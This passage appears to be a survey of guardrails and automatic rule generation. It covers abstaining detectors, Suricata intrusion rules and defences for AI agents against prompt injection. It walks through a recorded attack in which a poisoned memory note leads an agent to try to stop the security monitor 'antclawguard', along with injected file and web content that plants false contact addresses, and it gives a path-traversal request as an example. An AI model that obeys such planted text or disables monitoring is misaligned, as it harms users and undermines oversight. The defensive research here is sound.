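|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adapts | d² log T | 6d | Goel and colleagues |
| Known | Adapts | Order d log T | 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Fixed in advance | Order T^(3/4) | Order d²T^(3/4), times a logarithmic factor | Yu and Blanchard |
| Unknown | Fixed in advance | Order √(dT) | Order √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |

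The detector can also trade one kind of error for the other. When the distribution is unknown, Blanchard and colleagues' method can limit wrong verdicts to order T^α and abstentions on regular inputs to order dT^(1−α), for any α from 0 up to 1. They prove that no detector can beat this trade-off for every class. The constants still matter in practice. For intervals over a million rounds, the method's balanced setting guarantees only that wrong verdicts won't exceed about 9,700.

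Real attackers adapt to what a detector does. When the distribution is unknown, the guarantees against such attackers cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. Even then, the limit on wrong verdicts includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T, where p is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. With two features and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million, so the limit exceeds the number of rounds unless the constant in front of the term is very small. For two features, Edelman and Goel give a better guarantee, with a total error of order T^(2/3) apart from logarithmic factors.

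### Where the assumptions fail

All these guarantees assume that a fixed rule determines every label. The earlier question about picking locks breaks this assumption, because the same text needs different labels for the hobbyist and the burglar. A policy change also breaks it. When Sangfor's guardrail team makes requests for gambling help a new category of harm, labels that used to be correct become wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the rule changes between training and use.

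The main results also assume that the true rule belongs to a class the designer has chosen. If it doesn't, the detector may discard the best available rule because it gets a single label wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class errs on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below order √η. An unavoidable error rate of 1% could therefore lead to a total of around 10%, depending on the constant. Heinzler extends the round-by-round framework to random label errors, but only for threshold rules.

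Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs, which a guardrail handling live messages doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a detector once a day and flagging the rejected inputs for inspection. This could uncover a new kind of attack in the logs, but only after the model has answered the messages.

The round-by-round algorithms need true labels instead. Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example is a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and soon receives the correct answer. A guardrail gets no such automatic feedback. Some versions of the algorithms work without labels after abstentions, with nearly the same guarantees, but they still need one after every verdict. If the guardrail passes an attack and nobody notices, it never receives that label. In the version of Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm for a known distribution, the detector discards rules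 only after mistakes, so it discards none after an unnoticed miss.

Whether abstaining on an attack does harm depends on the default action. If an attacker injects 1,000 attacks and the detector abstains on all of them, its error as Goel and colleagues define it is zero.

- If the default is to block, that is a fair score, because no attack got through. Abstentions on harmless regular inputs become false alarms, for which the measure does charge.
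- If the default is to refer, reviewers have 1,000 extra cases. Kalai and Kanade's fixed cost describes this better, and the total grows with every input the attacker adds.
- If the default is to allow, all 1,000 attacks are misses.

If the system allows any input on which the detector abstains, the guarantees no longer hold, because the system as a whole can only allow or block, like a detector that must always answer. An attacker who finds one input on which the detector abstains can send it repeatedly.

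### Learning signatures from an attacker's examples

A rule generator learns from attack samples whose contents the attacker can choose. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes that any generator must make if it extracts common patterns from samples the attacker can manipulate.

As a simplified example, suppose an attack works only if it contains one particular string, and the attacker hides that string among 1,023 decoys. The generator receives a first sample with 1,024 strings and no information about which one the attack needs. A signature that requires all of them will miss the attack as soon as the attacker drops a decoy, while a signature that requires only one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of using the right one.

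The attacker can now send an input that contains half of the 1,024 strings. Flagging it is a mistake if the essential string is in the other half, because the input is then harmless, and passing it is a mistake if the essential string is in this half. Either answer is therefore wrong for 512 candidates, and the attacker can repeat the trick with half of those. For at least one choice of the essential string, the detector makes ten mistakes by the time only one candidate is left. A detector that always follows the majority of the remaining candidates never makes more than ten, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

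Abstaining can be much worse than guessing. Suppose the detector gives a verdict only when all the remaining candidates agree. The attacker sends a working attack without the first decoy, then one without the second, and so on. Each time, one candidate disagrees with the others, so the detector abstains, and the label eliminates only that candidate. The detector can abstain on 1,023 attacks this way. If the default is to allow, all of them get through, whereas the majority rule would have caught all but perhaps the last. Guessing does better here because the number of possible rules is small and the detector learns the true label every time. With infinitely many possible rules, as in the threshold example, there may be no limit on the number of wrong guesses.

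### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves a narrower theorem than NIST's June 2026 announcement suggests. NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists, had proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt can get past it. If that were established, no guardrail could learn to stop every novel attack.

The theorem is about checkers. A checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. Vassilev shows that for any checker, there is a true statement about the prompts a policy blocks that the checker can never verify. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

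1. Take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks.
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
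4. This program has to store the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n, it is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. If it ever stopped, it would be a short program that outputs a prompt which no short program can output. So it never stops, and the checker never verifies the statement for any x.

The unverifiable statement is about the length of computer programs, not whether x is harmful or whether a guardrail would block it. After the theorem, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. For example, a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, and there are facts about program length that its checker can't prove. Yet a simple text search enforces the policy perfectly. Policies about what a prompt means are much harder to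 enforce, but the proof doesn't rely on that difficulty.

Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real models, which limit prompt length. One branch of the proof covers the case in which short programs can output every blocked prompt. The statement about program length is then false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify it as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. Because the number of prompts is finite, a guardrail could in principle store the right verdict for each one. Vassilev is right that there are far too many to test, but that is only a practical limit.

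NIST uses the proof to recommend searching constantly for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. It adds that the proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts. The recommendations are sensible, but tests such as Yang and colleagues' support them better than the proof does. In those tests, Llama Guard blocked far fewer harmful requests once they were disguised.

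Even if there were prompts that no checker could prove either acceptable or unacceptable, a guardrail could still block them by abstaining on every prompt it failed to prove acceptable and treating each abstention as a block. This would stop the unprovable attacks, but also the harmless requests it could not prove acceptable. Vassilev's theorem puts no limit on how many harmless requests would be blocked.

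## Generating intrusion rules and returning none when checks fail

Current rule generators have no guarantees like those proved above. They test each new rule on examples, and they differ mainly in which tests they run and what they do when a rule keeps failing. Some return no rule, while others keep trying until one fires.

### What a Suricata rule looks like

Suppose a security camera has a web page for downloading recordings, and an attacker sends it the request `GET /download.cgi?file=../../etc/passwd`. Each `../` moves up one folder, so the camera returns a system file that lists its user accounts instead of a recording. This is called path traversal. A rule for it might be:

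```
alert http any any -> $HOME_NET any (
  msg:"Path traversal on camera download page";
  http.method; content:"GET";
  http.uri; content:"/download.cgi"; content:"file=../../etc/passwd";
  sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

Suricata's *Rules Format* divides a rule into an action, a header and options. The action here is `alert`; `drop` would also block the packet. The header limits the rule to web traffic from any address to the protected network, `$HOME_NET`. The options, in parentheses, include the conditions to match and a message for the analyst. `http.method` and `http.uri` each select a part of the request, and the `content` strings that follow each one must appear in that part. The rule fires only if every condition holds.

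Small mistakes can make a rule useless. Without its last `content` string, this rule would fire on every download. If it searched for the file name in the request's body instead of the URL, Suricata would still load the rule, but it would never fire, because a GET request normally has no body.

A rule can pass a syntax check and still contain mistakes. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten security experts to judge rules written by language models. The rules were valid Suricata syntax, but the experts considered them only partly fit for deployment. Many were not specific enough, and 12% of cases contained logical errors. The sample was small, with ten experts drawn from the 137 people the researchers contacted. Still, most of the 11 earlier generators they reviewed did not check syntax.

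### From one attack to a rule or to nothing

Yamamoto and Katsurai's system starts from a single attack request, such as the one to the camera, with no description of the vulnerability. A language model first picks the parameter the attack probably exploits, based on how the server probably uses it, such as to run a command or build a file path. In the camera request, that parameter is `file`. If no parameter is plausible, the system returns no rule.

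The model then writes a short Python condition that should be true of the attack value and false of ordinary values. Yamamoto and Katsurai call this condition a specification. The prompt includes the attack value and some representative ordinary values, which the system picks by clustering values from public recordings of device traffic.

To improve the condition, the system uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method for writing programs automatically. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the general loop. A synthesiser proposes a program that is correct on a few inputs, and a verifier searches for an input on which the program is wrong. If the verifier finds one, it adds this counterexample to the set of inputs and the synthesiser tries again. If none exists, the program is finished.

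For the camera, the model might first propose the condition "the value contains a slash". An ordinary request for `clips/monday.mp4` is a counterexample because it also contains a slash. The model might then propose "the value contains `../`", which still matches the attack but not the ordinary request.

Yamamoto and Katsurai's verifier cannot search all possible inputs. Instead, the language model writes a mock server that imitates the device, and the system checks four things:

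1. The attack request gets a valid response from the mock server.
2. Changing the chosen parameter changes how the server behaves.
3. Several ordinary values from real traffic do not satisfy the condition.
4. The server's log shows that it processed the parameter.

The system returns any failure to the model as a counterexample, with a diagnosis of the cause. It also records earlier attempts so that the model can avoid repeating them.

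*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that this kind of synthesis does not require a verifier that can prove a program correct. Without one, passing the checks is only evidence of correctness. Three of the four checks here depend on the mock server, and an error in the model's interpretation of the attack could also be built into that server.

The loop also needs a limit. According to *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), the method always finishes if the number of candidate programs is finite but may run forever if the number is infinite, as it is for Python conditions. Yamamoto and Katsurai stop after 13 rounds, a limit they chose by experiment, and return no rule. A suitable condition may still exist that the model failed to find in those rounds.

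Once a condition passes, a compiler that uses no language model builds the rule. It copies the method, path and attack value from the request, and looks for the parameter in the address of a GET request or the body of a POST request. A final test discards any rule that matches only on method and path. The system can therefore abstain when it finds no plausible parameter, when it runs out of rounds, or when the compiled rule is too general.

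The compiler builds the rule from the observed value, not from the condition that passed the checks. In the camera example, the checks would approve "contains `../`", but the compiler would use `../../etc/passwd`. The rule might then miss a request for `../../etc/shadow`, which the condition would have caught. The checks support the choice of parameter, but the system releases the finished rule without first running it on harmless traffic.

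### Results on 281 vulnerabilities

Yamamoto and Katsurai tested the system on 281 known vulnerabilities in devices from 49 vendors. They took 36 of the attack requests from recorded traffic and rebuilt the other 245 by hand from public exploit code and advisories. The 81.5% detection rate mentioned earlier amounts to about 687 of the 843 attempts over three runs. The system produced no rule in the other attempts, about 156. None of the system's rules fired on 281 harmless communications from real devices.

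They ran five other generators on the same attacks. RuleXploit, GRIDAI and a method by Moreno and colleagues use a language model to write the Suricata rule directly. CMIRGen and AutoCombo use clustering and pattern mining to find features that separate attacks from ordinary traffic. Every system with a language model used the same small 8-billion-parameter model.

| Generator | Attacks detected | Harmless communications flagged |
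|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and Katsurai | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| RuleXploit | 72.7% | 5.3% |
| GRIDAI | 69.5% | 0.5% |
| CMIRGen | 54.9% | 10.3% |
| AutoCombo | 40.9% | 4.3% |
| Moreno and colleagues | 14.7% | 0.0% |

The three methods that use a language model to write rules produced one for most attacks, but many of these rules never fired because they searched for the wrong string or in the wrong part of the request. When CMIRGen and AutoCombo failed, they usually produced no rule, because they found nothing distinctive in the request. A rule that never fires protects no better than a missing one, but it is harder to notice, because an operator who sees a rule for a vulnerability may assume that the network is covered.

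Whether Yamamoto and Katsurai's system produced a rule depended on the type of attack. It usually produced rules for path traversal and for command injection, in which the attacker slips an operating-system command into a parameter. Both kinds of attack contain telltale characters. The system often produced no rules for authentication bypass and information disclosure, which together made up 27% of the attacks. For example, a request for a camera's settings page may be routine if the sender has logged in and an attack if not, but it looks the same in both cases.

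These attacks are hard because they look ordinary rather than unfamiliar. They resemble the question about picking locks, a case for what Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity rejection. More rounds of refinement would not help, since any rule based on the request alone would also fire on legitimate users' requests. Yamamoto and Katsurai suggest testing on real or emulated devices, where a system could observe the server's state.

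### What abstaining bought

When Yamamoto and Katsurai removed the refinement loop, the detection rate fell from 81.5% to 41.3%. When they kept the loop but removed the diagnosis of each failure, the rate was 57.8%. The loop therefore helped the system find more rules. No harmless communication triggered a rule in either case, so the experiment gives no evidence that the loop prevented false alarms.

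Yamamoto and Katsurai say the false positive rate is low because each compiled rule applies to only one page and one parameter, so unrelated traffic rarely matches it. But when they tested a version without the compiler, in which the language model wrote the rules directly, the false positive rate was still zero, though detection fell to 70.8%.

A likely explanation is that the test for false alarms was too easy. A rule that requires `/download.cgi` cannot fire on traffic to a device that has no such page. Legitimate requests to the pages named in the rules would be a harder test. The sample was also small. Even if the rules flagged 1% of harmless communications in general, a sample of 281 would have about a 6% chance of producing no false alarms. GRIDAI's rate of 0.5% amounts to one or two communications per run.

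Yamamoto and Katsurai did not measure the benefit of abstaining, which would require issuing the best failed candidate from each of the 156 unsuccessful attempts and counting the attacks caught and the false alarms raised. With the penalties used earlier (100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm), a doubtful rule is worth issuing if it raises fewer than 20 false alarms for each additional attack it catches. Some of the discarded candidates might have met that standard.

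The 81.5% does not cover variants, so Yamamoto and Katsurai recommend that future benchmarks include several variants of each attack. Testing variants matters particularly for their design because its compiled rules depend on the observed attack value.

### Writing rules only where traffic offers evidence

Yamamoto and Katsurai's system receives a request that someone has already identified as an attack. *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes a system that starts a step earlier, with a recording of all the network traffic from a malware program running in an isolated test environment. Most of the traffic is routine, such as time checks and software updates, and RuleAutoPilot must decide whether any of it justifies a rule.

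It first removes traffic that matches patterns from 981 harmless programs. Across 1,296 malware recordings, this filter removed 88.8% of the background connections and 2.0% of the relevant ones. A language model then examines what remains for stable evidence that a Suricata rule can express. The evidence may be a specific indicator, such as the name of a server the malware contacts, or a pattern across several connections, such as their timing. If a connection has neither, the model writes no rule for it.

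Each rule must then load in Suricata, fire on the malware recording and not fire on any of 600 harmless recordings. If a rule fails, the system tries to repair it up to three times and discards it if it still fails. Some repairs are automatic, such as reversing the direction in the header. For the others, a language model receives the rule, the error and the relevant traffic.

Ur Rehman and colleagues compared the generated rules with ET Open, a public collection of rules written by experts. They ran both sets of rules on each recording and calculated an F1 score from the connections each set flagged. The table shows the effect of adding the checks one at a time.

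| Checks in use | F1 | Harmless recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Rule loads | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Rule loads and fires on the malware | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| Rule loads, fires on the malware and stays silent on harmless recordings | 0.539 | 0.006% |

Requiring rules to fire on the malware produced most of the gain in F1 but also increased false alarms, probably because some repaired rules that had never fired before now also fired on harmless traffic. The check on harmless recordings then removed nearly all the false alarms and hardly changed F1. Only three of the rules sent for repair had failed this check, so a few very broad rules seem to have caused most of the false alarms.

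The 0.006% is an average over the small sets of rules that the system wrote for each recording. Ur Rehman and colleagues used 200 harmless recordings for the final test, so the average implies about 16 cases in which a rule set raised an alarm on a harmless recording. An operator who deployed all the sets together would see a higher rate, between 0.5% and 8%, depending on how many of those alarms fell on the same recordings.

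RuleAutoPilot produced no valid rule for 211 of the 1,296 malware recordings, or 16%. The paper's coverage table implies about 191, but that is too low, because the paper also reports no valid rule for 207 of the 1,281 recordings with a known malware family.

All 211 recordings contained traffic that at least one expert rule flags, so Ur Rehman and colleagues score the abstentions as zero. Some of these abstentions were still reasonable. Some expert rules look for the fingerprint of an encrypted connection, a string of characters with no visible meaning, and nobody can tell from the traffic alone whether an unknown fingerprint belongs to malware.

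Other abstentions were due to the limits of the language model. Ur Rehman and colleagues compared several systems on 200 of the recordings, after discarding every rule that fired on the 600 harmless recordings. The systems included OpenClaw and Claude Code, general-purpose coding agents that received the same task.

| System | Language model | Recordings with a rule | Precision | Recall | Connections flagged, relative to expert rules |
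|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleAutoPilot | gpt-oss-120b | 79% | 0.523 | 0.610 | 1.17 times |
| OpenClaw | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 0.379 | 0.575 | 2.07 times |
| RuleAutoPilot | Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 0.618 | 0.830 | 1.49 times |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.536 | 0.967 | 10.99 times |

With gpt-oss-120b, RuleAutoPilot produced no rule for 42 recordings, 34 of them because the model classified all the traffic as background. With Claude Opus 5, it produced no rule for only about 10, so most of the 42 must have contained evidence that the weaker model missed. The weaker model's precision was 0.662 on the recordings for which it produced a rule, and 0.523 when abstentions count as zero.

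RuleAutoPilot had higher recall than OpenClaw despite abstaining more often. With the stronger model, abstaining looks more like a trade-off, because Claude Code covered more of the relevant traffic but flagged about 11 times as many connections as the expert rules did. The systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining. Precision also depends on the expert rules being complete, because a valid rule that flags something the experts overlooked counts as wrong.

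RuleAutoPilot also abstained less often on encrypted traffic, where its evidence was weaker. Encryption hides most of the content but usually leaves server names visible. RuleAutoPilot issued rules for 80.4% of recordings with little encryption, with an average precision of about 0.75. It issued rules for 88.2% of mostly encrypted recordings, with an average precision of about 0.40. The checks did not prevent this drop in precision because a rule can fire on the malware recording and not on the harmless ones, yet still flag the wrong connections.

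The system abstained reliably when there was no attack. On a separate set of 191 harmless recordings, the filter left nothing to examine in 126. The language model wrote a rule for only one of the other 65, and that rule flagged an outdated encryption protocol.

Ur Rehman and colleagues also tested the rules on recordings that had not been used to generate them. Within the same malware family, RuleAutoPilot's rules had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the expert rules. On other families, RuleAutoPilot's rules scored 0.06 and the expert rules 0.16. The rules therefore cover many variants of known malware but few new families. The tests did not include malware being changed to evade the rules.

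### Amazon's thresholds

Amazon uses a generator called RuleForge to write rules that label web requests as attempts to exploit particular vulnerabilities. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe how it turns public templates, each with a description of a vulnerability and examples of malicious requests, into rules. One published rule requires a specific page address and the string `../../` in the query, much like the camera rule. For each vulnerability, RuleForge writes five candidates in parallel and refines each up to five times. A candidate has to pass several tests:

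- **Synthetic requests.** A language model writes seven malicious requests and three harmless ones, and the rule must classify at least eight of the ten correctly.
- **A model judge.** Another language model estimates the probability that the rule avoids missing attacks, which must be at least 0.5, and the probability that it avoids false alarms, which must be at least 0.7.
- **Real traffic.** The rule must match requests from 10 to 500 internet addresses in a large sample of production traffic, and Amazon's threat intelligence must label more than 70% of those addresses as malicious. Rules that inspect the body of a request skip this test.
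- **Human review.** A security engineer decides whether to accept the rule.

The synthetic test is lenient. A rule that flags all seven malicious requests and two of the three harmless ones still passes. Garg and colleagues allow two errors because the language model sometimes mislabels its own test requests.

The test on real traffic is much stricter, but it could reject correct rules for novel attacks. If almost nobody has tried to exploit a vulnerability yet, a correct rule for it will match fewer than 10 addresses. The test treats that rule the same as an incorrect rule that matches nothing.

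Garg and colleagues put precision first because a false alarm would mark an ordinary user as an attacker. By Chow's rule, a cutoff of 70% makes sense if a false alarm is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. With the ratio used earlier, where a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff would be below 5%. The comparison is rough, because an address without a malicious label may still belong to an attacker.

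Garg and colleagues tested the judge on 50 vulnerabilities. They generated rules once with only the synthetic tests and once with the judge added, using its explanations to guide the next attempt. Both runs produced the same number of correct rules, but with the judge, 67% fewer rules caused false positives and 71% fewer matched no addresses. The paper doesn't report how many rules these percentages represent.

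Amazon added a separate judge because the rule generator was overconfident. Amazon reports that the generator rated almost all its own rules as good. The confidence scores it gave were always between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not help distinguish good rules from bad ones. Asking the judge how likely a rule was to fail worked better than asking how likely it was to succeed.

The judge can be overconfident too. Garg and colleagues compared its reasoning with an expert's on nine rules. The two agreed on six, but the judge missed faults the expert found in the other three. On 100 rules, it scored a good rule above a bad one 75% of the time. The judge and the generator also come from the same family of models, which may make the judge too favourable.

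In a separate experiment, Garg and colleagues gave RuleForge ordinary written descriptions of vulnerabilities, without example requests, and told it it could refuse to write a rule. It refused when they deliberately left out essential information. Given ten real descriptions, it wrote eight rules, and reviewers considered four of them usable. The most common problem with the other four was that no rule for web requests could have detected the attack. RuleForge therefore seems better at abstaining when a description is incomplete than when the attack is unsuitable for this kind of rule.

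### Repairing an old rule or writing a new one

When a new attack is a variant of one that an existing rule was meant to catch, a generator can widen that rule instead of adding another. *GRIDAI* describes a system that first runs its existing rules on the new attack. If one fires, the system leaves that rule unchanged. Otherwise, a language model compares the attack with the existing rules and a stored sample attack for each, then decides whether the new attack is a variant or a new type.

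If the system decides that an attack is a variant, it rewrites the old rule and requires the new version to fire on both the new attack and the stored sample. This limits the damage if that decision is wrong, because the rewritten rule is likely to fail the check when the two attacks have little in common. After repeated failures, the system reconsiders whether the attack is a variant. If it has to reconsider too many times, it writes a new rule.

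For a new type of attack, the system writes several candidate rules, tests whether each one loads and fires on the attack, and has the language model choose among those that pass. If none passes, the system tries again, and after a set number of failures it restarts the process. No step allows it to stop without a rule, so it finishes only when some rule fires on the attack.

GRIDAI's developers wrote rules from 75 real attacks of 43 types and tested them on 216 other attacks. The rules caught 95.4% of these and raised no false alarms on more than 18,000 harmless samples. To judge how well the system chose between repairing a rule and writing a new one, the developers treated attacks that matched the same expert rule as variants of each other. By this standard, the system was right in 96.9% of the cases that called for a repair but in only 60.5% of those that called for a new rule.

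Most of the apparent errors on new types arose because several expert rules look for the same string. For example, two of them look for `<?php`, which marks the start of PHP code. GRIDAI covered both with one rule and needed only 27 rules in total.

Repairing rules also reduced false alarms. When the developers made the system write a new rule for every attack, it produced 73 rules, caught 94.4% of the test attacks and flagged 1.4% of the harmless samples. When they kept the repairs but removed the stored sample attacks, the system chose correctly in only 68.8% of the cases that called for a repair. Detection fell to 86.6%, and the system flagged 0.9% of the harmless samples.

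The developers had selected the attacks by running expert rules on recorded traffic, so a working signature already existed for every attack in the test. These results are therefore weak evidence that a generator doesn't need to abstain. On Yamamoto and Katsurai's collection, which includes attacks with nothing distinctive in the request, GRIDAI detected only 69.5%. That comparison is not entirely fair to GRIDAI, because it used a much smaller language model. Many of the rules also never fired, although GRIDAI's own procedure should have rejected them.

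Any rule that fires on the attack request to the camera's settings page will also fire when the camera's owner opens the page, so a generator that cannot abstain has no good option. GRIDAI would accept such a rule because it checks rules only against attacks.

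## Generating defence rules for AI agents

A rule that protects a security camera can name the page, parameter and forbidden string in a web request, because web requests have a fixed format. An AI agent reads emails, web pages, repository files and its own saved notes, and an attacker who can write to any of these can give the model instructions in ordinary language. Some attacks insert false information instead of an instruction, such as a changed contact address that the agent then uses. A rule for an agent may therefore have to depend on what a text means, which a string search can't determine.

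With agents, defenders can also check tool calls. Most attacks do harm only when the agent calls a tool, for example to send money or run a command. A rule can check the tool's name and arguments just before the call runs, whatever text prompted it.

### One attack and three rules

Ruan and colleagues publish the record of one successful attack. A user asked an agent to prepare a computer for a stress test according to the user's standard procedure. The agent looked up the procedure in its memory file, where an attacker had planted a step to pause a security monitor called antclawguard. After three calls that searched and read files, the agent ran a command that tried to stop the monitor in three ways.

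A generator could draw very different rules from this record:

| Rule | What still gets past it | What it blocks by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Block any note with the planted procedure's title | The same step under another title | Almost nothing |
| Block every command that stops a service | Very little of this kind | Restarting a web server and much other routine maintenance |
| Block commands that stop, kill or disable a security monitor | Subtler sabotage, such as editing the monitor's settings | An administrator's request to update the monitor |

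The first rule is too narrow and the second too broad. The third targets the harmful action, so it would also work if the instruction came from an email or a web page. However, it would also block legitimate administrators, because the command looks the same whether they or an attacker issued it. The rule could require the user to confirm the command instead of blocking it.

### How CAITLYN writes a rule

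CAITLYN, the defence against prompt injection described earlier, runs scripted rules first and then uses a language model to check any text they don't flag. Liang and colleagues supply it with 24 defences, of which 14 are scripts and 10 are written instructions for the language model. Running all the scripts takes about 0.01 seconds, while the model usually takes two seconds or more. On attacks from four existing benchmarks, the scripts alone caught 3–48% and raised no false alarms. The full system caught 82–100% and flagged 3.2% of harmless texts. It blocked 13–19% of the harmless conversations in another benchmark, where they resemble attacks.

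When an attack gets past both layers, another part of CAITLYN tries to write a new rule. It can start from attack text that a user submits, or from signs that an agent is misbehaving, such as unusual tool calls, file changes or network connections. If it has only these signs, a language model searches for the text that caused them.

CAITLYN then uses counterexample-guided synthesis, as Yamamoto and Katsurai's system does, but it never gives the attack text to the model that writes the rules. The model gets a summary of the text's length, keywords, encoding and randomness, along with a few similar attacks from the existing collection. This makes it harder for the model to write a rule that merely copies the attack. The model proposes up to three candidate rules per round. A candidate must match every attack sample it was written for and flag no more than one of five harmless samples. If no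 candidate passes within five rounds and 40,000 tokens, CAITLYN issues no rule.

Five harmless samples are too few to reliably detect a bad rule. A rule that flags 10% of all harmless text would pass this test about 92% of the time. CAITLYN therefore later filters out rules broad enough to match ordinary content.

When CAITLYN has only suspicious behaviour to work from and no attack text, the new rule also goes through a trial period in which it logs matches but blocks nothing. The rule can start blocking after seven days or 50 scans with no false alarms and at least one confirmed attack. A rule written from actual attack text can skip the trial, depending on the operator's settings. The trial is a useful compromise between issuing a doubtful rule and issuing none, but 50 scans is a short trial. A rule that flags 2% of harmless text has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 harmless scans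 without a false alarm. Requiring a confirmed attack also makes rules for rare attacks less likely to pass, as Amazon's test on real traffic does.

### CAITLYN on new attacks

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark called *Emerging* to test the generator. It has 200 attacks in nine families, hidden in files, search results and web pages. Many look like ordinary records. In one, a file lists the correct security contact but gives an attacker's address in a later status field. Half of the attacks were available for writing rules, and the rest were held out.

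Before CAITLYN wrote any new rules, the attacks succeeded 77–80% of the time against three agents, compared with 76–78% with no defence. The scripts and the language model had stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo, but they made no difference here. They usually guessed, wrongly, that these novel attacks were harmless.

Liang and colleagues then gave the generator the attacks it had missed from the first half of the benchmark. It produced no rule in 59 of 77 runs. The other 18 runs produced 24 rules, and the filter for broad rules removed all but four. With those four in place, the attack success rate was 39–40% across all 200 attacks, including the half that the generator had learned from.

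A second experiment used only the held-out attacks and measured whether CAITLYN flagged them, without running any agents. The attack families arrived one at a time, and the generator saw only the attacks missed in the first half of each family. By the end it had written four rules, a different set from the earlier four. Detection rose from 16% to 30%, and the false positive rate stayed at 1.6%.

The results by family help explain why the two experiments look so different. The table gives the results for one agent, OpenClaw, and those for the other two were similar.

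| Attack families | Attacks that succeeded against OpenClaw, before and after new rules | Held-out attacks detected, before and after new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Status field, policy delta, search mirror | 73 of 75, then 0 | 4 of 38, then 4 |
| Freshness framing, latest event, directory alias | 73 of 77, then 69 | 3 of 38, then 3 |
| Ledger update | 8 of 8, then 8 | 0 of 4, then 4 |
| Mail follow-up | 0 of 20, then 0 | 0 of 10, then 10 |
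| Operational command | 0 of 20, then 0 | 9 of 10, then 9 |

In the experiment with agents, nearly all the improvement came from three attack families, in which the new rules stopped every attack. These included held-out attacks, so the rules also worked on attacks they were not written from. However, the rules mostly describe the form of the text. Each matches a single line of a certain length, with random-looking characters and a command that feeds text straight into a command shell. All 200 attacks came from ten templates, so the held-out attacks in a family probably have much the same form as the ones used to write the rules. Attackers who know what such rules match can often reword their text to avoid them.

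In the detection experiment, the 14 additional detections were four ledger updates and ten mail follow-ups. Mail follow-ups never succeeded against any of the three agents, even with no defence, so only the four ledger updates were a kind of attack known to work on these agents. The starting figure of 16% has the same problem, because nine of those 16 detections were operational commands, which also never succeeded.

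The two sets of rules helped against entirely different attack families. The generator produced no rule for the status-field and search-mirror attacks in the detection experiment, but four rules from the other experiment stopped all of those attacks on OpenClaw. So a workable rule may still exist when this generator returns nothing.

How the missed attacks were grouped probably explains much of the difference. A candidate rule must match every attack in its group, and the experiment with agents spread the missed attacks over 77 runs, so most groups must have been small. In the detection experiment, one run had to cover a whole family. When Liang and colleagues gave the generator the missed attacks from all nine families at once, it produced no valid rule, and detection stayed at 16%. Requiring a rule to match every sample makes sense for variants of one attack, but that requirement is nearly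 impossible to meet for a mixture of unrelated attacks. The attacks could be grouped by family because the benchmark had labelled them, but an operator's logs would have no such labels.

The steady false positive rate is more encouraging. The published rates are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a pool of 250 harmless texts. If the new rules flagged another 1% of harmless text in general, a pool of that size would show no new false alarms only about 8% of the time.

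### When other generators write nothing

Three other systems learn rules from an agent's failures. Ruan and colleagues use successful attacks to write policy text and blocking patterns. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has an agent repair the damage after an incident and then write a rule against similar plans. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) turns harmful sessions into written policies, each with a stated scope.

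| System | Starts writing a rule when | Writes no rule when | Tests a new rule on harmless examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | An attack gets through or an agent behaves oddly | No candidate passes within the limits | Yes, on five, followed by a filter for broad rules |
| Ruan and colleagues | An attack succeeds in a training run | No tool call did the harm, or the failures don't justify a new pattern | None described |
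| Xiao and colleagues | A check finds that harm has occurred | No check finds harm | None described |
| Le and colleagues | A model judges a finished session harmful | The model judges the session harmless, or an existing policy already covers it | None described |

Only the first two systems can examine a known attack and abstain from writing a rule because the evidence doesn't support one. Whether the other two write a rule depends mainly on whether they detect the harm. An undetected attack produces no rule, but that is a missed detection rather than an abstention.

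### Blocking patterns and policy text

Ruan and colleagues use a language model to sort each successful attack into one of two groups. If the attack's record contains a dangerous tool call that a pattern could catch with few false alarms, the attack goes to a model that writes blocking patterns. All other attacks, and any that the sorting model classifies with confidence below 0.55, go to a model that writes policy text for the agent to read.

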